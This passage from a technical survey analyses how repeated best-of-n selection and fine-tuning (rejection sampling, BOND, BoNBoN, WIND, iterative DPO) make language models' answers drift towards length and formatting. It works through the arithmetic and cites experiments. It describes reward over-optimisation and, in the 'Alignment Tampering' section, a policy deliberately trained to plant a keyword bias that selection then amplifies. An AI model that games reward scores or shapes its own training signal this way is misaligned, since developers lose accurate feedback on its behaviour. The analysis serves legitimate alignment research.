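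The reward levelled off in the fixed runs, earliest for the smallest $n$, and kept rising in the iterative ones. Both kinds of run reached essentially the same reward for a given KL divergence, which supports the identity's prediction for reward. The reported results don't include style features, so only the algebra supports the prediction for length.

Repeated rounds can select very strongly with relatively few answers. Three rounds of best-of-4 need 12 answers per prompt, whereas best-of-64 needs 64. Using the same 12 answers in a single best-of-12 round would lengthen the example's answers by 78 tokens, compared with 112 over the three rounds. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an $n$ eventually over-optimises the reward, so that the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. A developer who considers four candidates mild selection can reach the same point after a few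 rounds.

The table shows results for the sleep question over four rounds of best-of-4. The KL and win-rate columns assume exact fine-tuning. The win rate is how often the reward model scores the new policy's answer above the original's. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed $n/(n+1)$ for best-of-n.

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | KL, at most | Win rate, at most | Added tokens, exact fine-tuning | Added tokens, spread restored |
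|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 80% | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 94% | 85 | 99 |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 98% | 112 | 148 |
| 4 | Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 136 | 198 |

With exact fine-tuning, the drift accumulates, but each round adds less than the one before: 49 tokens, then 35, 28 and 23. The drift slows because the selected answers have similar rewards. After one round, the standard deviation of the reward has fallen to 70% of its original value. The standard deviation of length has hardly changed, from 120 to 115 tokens, because most of the variation in length is unrelated to the reward, and selection doesn't reduce it. The correlation between reward and length therefore drops from 0.40 to 0.29, and the next selection has less effect on length. Since $e_N$ is never more than $\sqrt{2\log N}$, ten rounds could add at most about 253 tokens.

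The bound on the KL divergence, by contrast, rises by 0.64 in the first round, 1.20 in the second and 1.34 in the third, and the increase approaches $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ per round. In runs with Google's Gemma models, Sessa and colleagues also saw the KL divergence from the starting policy grow linearly. A developer who tracked only the KL divergence could easily conclude that drift was continuing at the same rate, or even speeding up, when the change in length was already slowing.

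Real fine-tuning is inexact, so a short run may move the policy's average towards the winners' without making its answers as uniform as theirs. If every round restores the original spread and correlation, each adds the same 49 tokens, as in the table's last column, and ten rounds would add 494. A light run may also close only part of the gap between the two averages. If each round closes half of it and the spread stays the same, three rounds add 74 tokens instead of 148. The reward model, candidates and prompts are the same in both cases, so the selection step alone doesn't determine the drift.

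### Features that an answer either has or lacks

A list is either there or not, so the formula for normal features is only a rough guide. The exact calculation is easy if the reward model always scores an answer with a list above one without. Suppose 30% of the policy's answers to the sleep question have a list. The winner of four lacks one only if all four candidates do:

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%, \qquad 1 - 0.24^4 \approx 99.7\%$$

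Exact fine-tuning on the winners brings the share of answers that are lists to 76% after one round and 99.7% after two. Further rounds can change almost nothing on that prompt.

This selector is extreme. If a list instead adds half a standard deviation to a reward that is otherwise normally distributed and depends on the answer's content, the share of answers with lists rises from 30% to 41% after one round, 50% after two and 58% after three. In this case, many answers without lists win because their content is better.

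The average over a prompt set also hides how much the prompts differ. If every prompt gets lists 30% of the time, the always-prefer-lists selector raises the average to almost 100%. Now suppose half of the prompts get lists 60% of the time and the other half, such as the question about the boiling point of water, never get them. The average is still 30%, but it rises only to 49% after one round, and selection alone cannot raise it past 50% because the second half never produces a list to select. Fine-tuning on lists from the first half might still lead the model to use them in the second.

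Rare features behave in the opposite way at first. If 1% of answers have a list and the reward model always prefers lists, picking the best of four candidates each round raises the share to 4%, then 15%, then 47%. The drift accelerates, even though the reward model hasn't changed, because more sets of candidates contain a list to select. Only about one set in 25 does when the share is 1%, compared with nearly half when it is 15%. A feature that is almost absent at the start can look harmless after one round and dominate two or three rounds later.

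### Selection that leaves room for chance

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a softer selection rule, in which a higher score only makes an answer more likely to win. They had in mind users of image generators, who see several versions of a picture and pick one, which may later end up in training data. With $K$ candidates, the probability of picking candidate $k$ is

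$$\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so an answer with a list bonus of 0.41 wins 60% of otherwise equal comparisons instead of all of them.

When $K$ is very large, one round of selection and exact retraining multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the expression DPO starts from. The two are identical when $\beta = 1/t$, so three rounds give the same policy as optimal reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1/3, and ten rounds the same as a penalty of 0.1. Each extra round therefore lets the policy move further from the starting model, just as lowering the penalty would.

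For the sleep question, if 30% of answers are lists at the start and the list bonus is 0.41, the share of lists rises to 39% after one round, 49% after two and 59% after three. The share rises more slowly with fewer candidates, because with $K$ candidates no answer can become more than $K$ times as likely in a round. With four candidates, it is 37% after one round instead of 39%.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a minimum gain per round for any $K$:

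$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. If the list bonus is the only source of differences in reward, the bound guarantees that the share of lists rises by at least 5 percentage points in the first round with four candidates. The actual rise is just under 7. The gain depends on the variance, so it continues as long as some answers score higher than others. In the limit, only the highest-scoring answers remain and the variance is zero. Those answers keep the same relative proportions as in the original model.

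The theorem is about reward, so it implies a change in style only if style is correlated with reward, and the direction of the change depends on the sign of that correlation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines the same loop when some of the selection works against what users want, and finds the model vulnerable where the selected data are negatively correlated with the users' reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) extends the theory to selection by several different preferences.

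One remedy in the paper is to mix reference data, such as human-written answers or samples from the original model, into every round. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of selected data to reference data. Provided that $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the policy never gets further from the reference distribution than

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$$

however many rounds follow. The condition is strict. It means that selected answers make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or less than a quarter with four candidates. At one selected answer for every five reference answers, the limit with four candidates is a KL divergence of 0.92. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on winners, gets no protection from this result.

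These theorems all assume that the model learns the selected distribution perfectly. The experiments use artificial two-dimensional data and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. None of the experiments involves text. In each of ten rounds on CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing only airplanes.

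A second run resembles style drift more closely. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, so it was not designed to favour any class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward model meant to measure completeness could favour lists in the same indirect way.

With reference images added at $\lambda = 1/2$, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before settling. The theorem does not cover that ratio for any $K$ of three or more, so reference data may help more than the proof guarantees. It is unknown how far this applies to chat answers.

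### Measured shifts without any training

Best-of-n sampling with no fine-tuning afterwards is a good way to measure the push from selection on its own.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with Llama-3-8B-it, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. One reward model was trained on artificial pairs that favoured both bold type and lists. On matched pairs, it scored the bold version higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

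These increases of 9 and 7 percentage points are small given the reward model's strong preference for lists. If it had always chosen a list when one was available, and all prompts had been alike, best-of-4 alone would have raised the share of lists from 57% to about 97%. The increases were probably smaller because, as in the sleep example, answers to the same prompt also differ in content, and on many prompts the policy either always or never writes a list.

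Bold type and lists also became more common when Zhang and colleagues selected answers with the baseline reward model, which was trained without artificial pairs or any of the formatted answers. Part of that increase may be legitimate, if the better answers tended to be formatted.

The best figures on length come from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three rounds of iterative DPO, adding a length penalty from the second round on, and then applied best-of-n to the finished model. The reward model was Starling-RM-34B, which had also labelled the training pairs.

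| Selection | Average length (characters) | Increase | Win rate, raw | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,045 | – | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-8 | 2,259 | 214 | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Best-of-64 | 2,340 | 295 | 63.0% | 61.6% |

The increase at best-of-8 implies that $\rho\,\sigma_f$ is about 150 characters, or somewhat under 40 tokens at four characters per token. The sleep example assumes 48 tokens, which is the right order of magnitude. With the 150-character value, the formula predicts an increase of 352 characters at best-of-64, but the measured increase was 295, so length rose more slowly than the normal model predicts. That would happen if length affects reward less in long answers, as the fitted curves of Zhao and colleagues suggest, but two points from one model cannot establish the cause.

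The win rates are against GPT-4 Preview, and the length-controlled version adjusts statistically for differences in length. The length-controlled win rate rose by 11 points between no selection and best-of-64, nearly as much as the raw rate. This suggests that the longer answers were also better, at least according to GPT-4, which was the judge. However, the model had already been corrected for length by a penalty in training, which may have removed some of the habits that selection would otherwise have amplified. The shift could be larger in an uncorrected model.

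In both studies the reward model was the likely source of $\rho$, but $\rho$ can also come from the policy. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by deliberately training a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on prompts containing "can you", its good answers mentioned the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on the rankings. With this reward model, the share of selected answers containing the word rose from 20% with one sample to 60% with best-of-16.

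GPT-4.1 was not biased towards the word. When shown pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. The researchers then repeated the selection with outside reward models that had no bias towards the word, and the word's frequency still rose as $n$ grew. The frequency stopped rising with $n$ only when they made the answers with and without the word equally good.

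A policy whose most careful answers also happen to have headings would drift towards headings in the same way. Matched pairs would not reveal the problem, because they hold content constant. The size of the effect in this experiment is weak evidence about ordinary models, since the researchers deliberately linked the word to quality. A developer can check for such a link by sampling several answers per prompt and comparing the style of the best-scored answers with the style of all candidates.

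### What would make the drift accelerate

With a fixed reward model and a feature such as length, the calculations so far give either constant or shrinking increments. The increments can grow instead if the spread of lengths rises with the average, which may happen because a policy that writes longer answers has more room to vary. If fine-tuning keeps the standard deviation at 40% of the mean instead of at 120 tokens, every round multiplies the length by about 1.165, and the average goes from 300 tokens to 349, 407 and 474. Developers can check whether the spread shrinks, holds or grows by measuring it between rounds, which takes little extra work once they have sampled the answers.

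Retraining the reward model between rounds can help keep it accurate, but it can also speed up the drift, because the new preference data consists of answers from a policy that has already drifted. If the better answers in that data are also longer, the new reward model can learn a stronger link between length and reward than the old one did. The same can happen with a language model judge that also trains on the policy's outputs.

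In the sleep example, the old reward model's correlation with length drops to 0.29 after one exact round, so the second round adds only 35 tokens. A retrained reward model with a correlation of about 0.42 among the new answers would make the second round add 49 tokens, as the first did, and a higher correlation would make the drift accelerate. If fine-tuning restores the spread and each new reward model is a little more biased than the last, with correlations of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the total drift after one, two and three rounds is 49, 111 and 185 tokens.

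Retraining doesn't necessarily work in this direction. Annotators who see many overlong answers may start choosing shorter ones, and a reward model trained on those choices would push length back down. Hahm and colleagues tried repeated retraining to fix their keyword problem, but report that it could not fully do so without lowering answer quality. The outcome depends on which answers are preferred in the new comparisons. A developer can test the effect by running the same matched pairs and the same best-of-n comparison on each new reward model before using it.

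## Fine-tuning on the winners

How much of the winners' style the policy picks up depends on the loss, the starting checkpoint, and whether the training data also includes other answers. Some losses can push the policy's style beyond that of the winners.

### Covering the winners or concentrating on them

Write $\pi_n$ for the best-of-n policy. With enough winners, minimising the plain fine-tuning loss amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence:

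$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_n(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This average runs over the winners, so it is large if the policy would almost never write an answer that often wins. Minimising it pushes the policy to cover every kind of answer that wins. The backward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n)$, averages over the policy's own answers instead. It is large if the policy writes answers that best-of-n would almost never return, but it can stay small if the policy concentrates on a few kinds of answer that best-of-n often returns.

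A policy that matched $\pi_n$ exactly would bring both divergences to zero, but when the match is imperfect, the policy's style can depend on which divergence is minimised. Suppose the winners contain a list on 99% of prompts in one group and 50% in another group of the same size, and the policy can learn only a single rate of list use for both. Minimising the forward divergence gives 74.5%, the average among the winners. Minimising the backward divergence averages the log odds instead and gives 91%, so the policy uses lists more often than the winners do. Real policies can adjust their list use to the prompt better than this, so the example exaggerates the difference.

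Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise the backward divergence with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They show that this objective is at least as large as a simpler expression that gives very similar results when they train on it directly:

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log F(r(x,y))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

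Here $F(r(x,y))$ is the share of the original policy's answers that score lower than $y$. The first term favours answers that rank high among the original policy's answers, and the second keeps the new policy close to the original. A larger $n$ gives the ranking more weight.

Because only the rank counts, a huge bonus from the reward model for headings has no more effect than one just large enough to put answers with headings first. Because of the logarithm, moving an answer from the bottom 1% to the bottom 10% gains as much as moving it from there to the top. A style bonus that lifts a good answer to first place therefore has less effect than one that lifts a poor answer off the bottom. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make the policy less likely to raise its score without improving its answers.

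Their own method, BOND, combines both divergences:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n)$$

They estimate an answer's rank by sampling other answers to the same prompt and counting how many score no higher. In their news-summarisation test with $n=8$, weighting the two divergences equally ($w=0.5$) reduced both and raised the answers' ranks about as much as using the backward divergence alone. Using the forward divergence alone, which is plain fine-tuning, raised the ranks less.

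The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt at each step, one from the policy and two from the anchor, the slower-moving copy of the policy. It fine-tunes on the better anchor answer. It also gives the policy's answer a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is $-\tfrac14\log 16 = \log\tfrac12$, the same as its log rank. In this part of the loss, a missing heading lowers the reward only if it makes the policy's answer score below both anchor answers.

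J-BOND updates the anchor at every step as a moving average of the policy's weights, for example 98% old anchor and 2% current policy. Sessa and colleagues compared this with copying the policy into the anchor every 50 steps, using Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models. Both runs gained the same reward, but the moving average kept the KL divergence from the starting model significantly lower. This suggests that some of the change in the run with periodic copying did not increase the reward.

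The moving average doesn't keep the policy close to its starting style, though, because after 500 steps the initial anchor makes up less than 0.01% of the average. J-BOND's optional extra KL penalty also measures distance from the moving anchor, so it slows the drift but doesn't limit the total. Google used J-BOND for released models, including Gemma 1.1.

Both groups judge side effects mainly by KL divergence rather than by length or format. Amini and colleagues' sample summaries may show a style change. For a Reddit post about a couple in a dull routine, the original model begins "I'm stuck in a rut", while their trained model drops the "I" and writes "Been happily living together for 2yr+". The model they trained with ordinary PPO also drops the "I". One post is weak evidence, but a habit like this could spread through a model's answers without noticeably changing the reward or the KL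 divergence.

### Training on the worst answer as well

Plain fine-tuning ignores the losing answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also use the lowest-scoring one. They calculate how much more an exact best-of-n policy favours the best answer over the worst, compared with the original policy. On average, the log of the ratio between their probabilities rises by

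$$g_n = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

which is 1 for two candidates, 5.5 for four and about 18 for eight. Their loss combines plain fine-tuning with a squared error on this number:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_b)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_b)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_b)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - g_n\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y_b$ is the best answer and $y_w$ the worst. The squared term is a form of IPO, a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers. With enough data, the best-of-n policy minimizes both terms.

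Each term makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose the original policy gives both answers a log probability of −100. Training can reach the target gap of 18 by moving them to −91 and −109, or by moving them to −150 and −168. The squared term is the same in both cases, but the second makes both answers far less likely and shifts the probability to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. When Gui and colleagues trained on the squared term alone, the probability tended to shift to very long answers. The fine-tuning term prevents this because its loss rises sharply when the best answer's log probability falls to −150.

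DPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it allows the same drift. A policy trained this way can produce longer answers even if the reward model is indifferent to length and the preferred answers are no longer than the rejected ones. A matched-pair test of the reward model would not reveal this risk.

Any real length bias also shows up more strongly in best-and-worst pairs than in the winners alone. In the sleep example, the best of four answers is on average about 49 tokens longer than a typical one, and under the same normal assumption the worst is about 49 tokens shorter, so the pair differs by about 99 tokens. BoNBoN's target accounts for this because $g_n$ is the gap that best-of-n itself would produce, but an arbitrary DPO setting on the same pairs isn't calibrated this way.

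### BoNBoN's evidence on length

Gui and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using two datasets. One had 106,754 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, restricted to responses under 500 characters. The other had 14,764 prompts to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then sampled up to eight answers per prompt and scored them with a public reward model based on DeBERTa. They also trained DPO and IPO baselines at several penalty strengths, both on the datasets' original answer pairs and on the best and worst of eight sampled answers.

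BoNBoN reached a high win rate against the starting model with little change in average answer length. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only at settings that moved the model much further from its starting point, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. The paper plots the lengths, but its text gives no figure more exact than "nearly doubling".

In one example, when asked for a list of dirty words, the BoNBoN model refuses in seven words, the DPO model in 29 and the IPO model in 55, although all three had win rates of around 85%. The comparison on the same best-and-worst pairs matters more because the methods differ only in the loss. BoNBoN still came closest to best-of-n in that comparison.

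BoNBoN trains a model to imitate best-of-n, so it does not protect against a biased reward model. Gui and colleagues prove that no policy with the same KL divergence can beat best-of-n's win rate by more than one percentage point, and they take this as a reason to expect few side effects. But the theorem does not limit changes in length. If the reward model favours length, best-of-n will tend to select longer answers, and a perfect copy of best-of-n will produce longer answers too. Best-of-8 changed length very little in Gui and colleagues' experiment but lengthened answers by about 10% in Liu and colleagues' test, where BoNBoN would have had to reproduce that increase to match best-of-8.

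The experiment used the same reward model to select the training answers and judge the results, so the win rates don't show whether people would prefer the shorter answers. It also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on short dialogues, which rarely call for headings or long lists, so it is a weak test of changes in formatting. Gui and colleagues also found large differences in length that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect.

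The experiments used only one round of training. In theory, the near-optimal trade-off between win rate and KL divergence should hold over repeated rounds, because two exact rounds of best-of-8 equal one round of best-of-64. But the length change would grow. Under the normal model, the total shift after two rounds would be about 1.65 times the first-round shift, which is still small if the first shift was small. Both predictions assume that the trained policy closely matches best-of-8, because the next round's candidates include any errors left by training.

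An independent test by Amini and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the match is always close. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Their own method produced 50% of these runs, DPO 42%, and BoNBoN and PPO 4% each. On Reddit summaries, BoNBoN and DPO were competitive with little randomness in sampling, but much worse at higher temperatures. A developer who needs four different candidates for the next round will usually want some randomness, so this weakness matters more for repeated training than for a single finished model. The team was comparing a rival with its own method, and it didn't test length.

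The two groups also tried plain fine-tuning on the winners and got results that seem to conflict. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the starting model, while Amini and colleagues found that the model moved too far from its starting point for the reward it gained. Both results may be right, since their tasks and training settings differed. A light run closes little of the gap to the winners, while a heavy run on one winner per prompt may also teach the model incidental wording unrelated to the reward. The size of the shift from plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on how long and how hard the developer trains.

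### A limit set by the starting model

None of these losses determines by itself where repeated rounds will end. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove that exact best-of-n, repeated indefinitely, ends at a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time according to the reward model. Their method, WIND (for "win rate dominance"), adds a penalty on distance from the starting model. It looks for a policy $\pi^*$ that satisfies

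$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi^*)$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ scores higher than one from $\pi^*$, with ties counting as half. The policy competes against itself, and training stops changing it once any further gain in win rate would cost more in KL divergence.

With the earlier selector, which always scores a list above an answer without one and ignores everything else, a list's win probability is exactly 0.5 higher than that of an answer without a list, whatever the opponent does. At the solution, the log odds of a list are $0.5/\beta$ higher than in the starting model. If 30% of answers had lists at the start, the share settles at 54% for $\beta = 0.5$ and at 98% for $\beta = 0.1$. Repeated best-of-n without the penalty would take it to 100%. WIND can therefore limit the drift, but only a fairly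 strong penalty keeps it small, and that penalty also restrains changes that improve the answers.

Yang and colleagues also describe a version of iterative best-of-n that applies this restraint in every round. It multiplies an answer's probabilities under the best-of-n policy, the current policy and the starting model, each raised to a chosen power, and rescales the result. An answer needs a reasonable probability under all three to remain likely. Yang and colleagues present WIND mainly as a way to reach nearly the same limit with less computation, and they compare its benchmark performance and training compute with J-BOND's, but not its style.

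### Which checkpoint to train

After collecting new winners, the developer can use them to continue training the latest policy or to train an earlier checkpoint. Starting from the earlier checkpoint only partly protects against drift, because the latest policy wrote the training answers.

How much protection it gives depends on how completely the model learns from its data. Let $d_k$ be the drift in average length after round $k$, let $\Delta$ be the extra length of each round's winners, and let $\kappa$ be the share of the gap between the starting checkpoint and the training answers that one run closes. The two choices give

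$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \kappa\Delta \quad\text{(continue)}, \qquad d_{k+1} = \kappa\,(d_k + \Delta) \quad\text{(restart)}$$

With $\Delta$ fixed at 49 tokens and the spread of lengths restored each round, the drift develops as follows.

| Share of gap closed | Starting point | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Latest policy | 25 | 49 | 74 | none |
| 50% | Original checkpoint | 25 | 37 | 43 | 49 |
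| 90% | Latest policy | 44 | 89 | 133 | none |
| 90% | Original checkpoint | 44 | 84 | 121 | 445 |
| 100% | Either | 49 | 99 | 148 | none |

Restarting helps a great deal when training is light but hardly helps when it is thorough. A restarted model also needs more improvement to match the latest policy's quality, so the developer will often train it for longer, which raises $\kappa$ and reduces the benefit.

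Restarting from a clean checkpoint can still preserve behaviour that the new data doesn't touch, which is consistent with the better transfer to other tasks that Singh and colleagues saw. If the training prompts are all mathematics problems, the model may keep its old style in ordinary conversation. Restarting preserves less in a chat pipeline whose prompts cover most of what users ask.

Current pipelines can also carry style from one training method into another. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a Tencent report on a vision-language model for physical-world agents such as robots, describes two stages of reinforcement learning followed by fine-tuning on reasoning data produced by rejection sampling. If the reinforcement-learned model in a pipeline like this writes the data and the developer then trains an earlier checkpoint on it, the checkpoint picks up habits from training it never went through.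 Selecting only correct answers doesn't prevent this, because a correctness check doesn't measure style.

### Which answers to include

The simplest choice is to train only on the latest winners. The developer can also keep the winners from every round or add human-written answers. Touvron and colleagues partly switched to keeping earlier winners while working on Llama 2. The next table applies the same arithmetic to these mixes, assuming the model learns each one fully. The human-written answers average 300 tokens, the same as the original policy's.

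| Training answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest winners only | 49 | 99 | 148 | 198 | none |
| Winners from all rounds, in equal numbers | 49 | 74 | 91 | 103 | none |
| 80% latest winners, 20% human-written | 40 | 71 | 96 | 117 | 198 |

Keeping every round's winners slows the drift because the older, shorter answers stay in the data. Answers still get longer every round, but by less each time: 49 tokens in the first round, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three. After ten rounds, the total increase is 145 tokens instead of 494.

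The result changes if the developer pools the candidates from all rounds and keeps only the highest-scored answer to each prompt. An old answer then survives only if it outscores the new ones, so it no longer slows the drift. With exact fine-tuning, including earlier winners in the selection makes two rounds of best-of-4 equivalent to best-of-20 instead of best-of-16, and three rounds equivalent to best-of-100 instead of best-of-64. In the sleep example, three rounds would add 120 tokens rather than 112. Using data from all rounds can therefore slow drift or speed it up, depending on how the developer selects the answers.

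Human-written answers pull the policy towards their average. If they are 100 tokens shorter than the original policy's answers, the limit in the table falls by 100 tokens, and if they are longer it rises. Unlike the bound Ferbach and colleagues proved, this limit exists for any share of human answers, but it depends on the assumption that $\Delta$ stays fixed.

That assumption is doubtful here, because a model that learns the mix exactly will write in the human style about 20% of the time and in the winners' style otherwise, rather than blending the two. If the two styles differ by 200 tokens on average, the standard deviation of length rises from 120 to 144. Because of this added variation, the next selection adds 59 tokens instead of 49 if the correlation between length and reward stays the same.

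How the human answers are chosen also matters. A chat developer might filter them by reward, as Gulcehre and colleagues did with human translations. If the reward model gave lists higher scores, most of the remaining answers would contain lists, and they would do much less to restrain the drift. Selecting answers by a different standard, such as editors' judgement, would avoid this.

A model may also learn less from answers it didn't write. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, training on the best and worst of the model's own eight answers gave substantially better results than training on the datasets' original answers, which other language models had written. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about human-written text, but it suggests that a developer who adds outside answers to limit drift should check how much they reduce the improvement from training.

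## How large the drift was in controlled experiments

The answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model grew by about 12%, from an average of 1,324 characters to 1,487, over four rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They grew by 42% over four rounds of iterative DPO from the same starting model. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both results as baselines for its own method. Other iterative DPO experiments report far larger changes, including a fourfold increase in length, but they used different models, selectors and amounts of data. The effect of the training method is therefore hard to judge except by comparing results within one experiment.

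### Training on winners only

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions and to grade answers on a five-point scale. In each round, the model answered several thousand new prompts and graded its answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-graded ones. They tested every version on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder user requests. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of older GPT-4 models. Answer lengths are in characters for AlpacaEval and probably in tokens for Arena-Hard.

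| Version | AlpacaEval length | Win rate, raw (%) | Win rate, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard length | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,324 | 5.96 | 8.73 | 652 | 6.3 |
| Round 1 | 1,385 | 6.71 | 9.04 | 656 | 5.4 |
| Round 2 | 1,406 | 7.33 | 9.58 | 638 | 6.6 |
| Round 3 | 1,451 | 6.96 | 8.82 | 606 | 4.6 |
| Round 4 | 1,487 | 5.59 | 6.63 | 610 | 4.5 |

On AlpacaEval the answers got longer in every round, by 61, 21, 45 and 36 characters. The total increase is probably real, but the differences between rounds are too small to interpret. If the change in length per round has a standard deviation of 600 characters across prompts, the average change over 805 prompts has a standard error of $600/\sqrt{805} \approx 21$ characters. The four increments could therefore come from steady drift or from drift that was slowing down.

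The same four rounds made answers about 6% shorter on Arena-Hard. Whether answers get longer or shorter can therefore depend on the prompt set, and a developer who tests only on AlpacaEval could wrongly conclude that the model has become wordier on all prompts.

The answers on AlpacaEval also kept getting longer after they had stopped improving. The length-controlled win rate peaked after the second round and had fallen below its starting value by the fourth, while the answers gained another 81 characters. Better content therefore can't explain the extra length in those last two rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in win rate to overfitting.

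Wang and colleagues measured a gain of 61 characters in the first round, much less than the 214 that best-of-8 alone added in Liu and colleagues' test. One likely reason is the coarse grading scale. If several answers to a prompt get a 4, the choice among them is arbitrary and can't favour length. A reward model with a continuous score almost never produces ties, so it selects more strongly. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with such a model could therefore cause more drift than in Wang and colleagues' test.

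Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also tried training on winners alone. They fine-tuned a model on the original data plus 11,254 answers that their model had graded 5 out of 5, its top grade. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, and they could not find a configuration that helped. They don't report how long its answers were. Their result fits the small changes in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and it may explain why researchers who want large gains in win rate have mostly studied DPO.

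### Training on the losing answers too

In Wang and colleagues' iterative DPO baseline, known as self-rewarding training, the model again graded its own answers, but DPO trained it on both the best and the worst answer to each prompt. The first round is the fairest comparison because both runs started with the same model as policy and judge. In that round, DPO added 243 characters, four times as many as training on winners alone. From the second round on, each run had its own judge, so later differences may come partly from the grading. The two methods also need different training settings, and longer or more aggressive fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

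The gradient of the DPO loss shows why the losing answers matter. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, one training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Supervised fine-tuning has only the first of the two gradients, so the policy stops changing once it uses headings as often as the winners do. With DPO, if only the preferred answer has headings, the policy keeps moving towards headings until $\hat r$ is large, even if it already uses them more often than the winners did. If both answers have headings, their contributions mostly cancel.

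Another baseline in the same study was SPIN, a self-play method in which the preferred answer always comes from a dataset and the rejected one from the current model. Average length went from 1,324 characters to 1,712, then 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404, a net change of only 80 characters despite swings of more than 500. A plausible explanation is that once the model's answers had become long, training against them pushed the model back towards short ones.

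Yuan and colleagues saw much more growth with a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written answers and grading examples, then ran two rounds of DPO. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each three times, and the researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. Average length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after the first round and 2,552 after the second, even though the grading instructions said an answer could earn the fifth point only if it was "without extraneous information".

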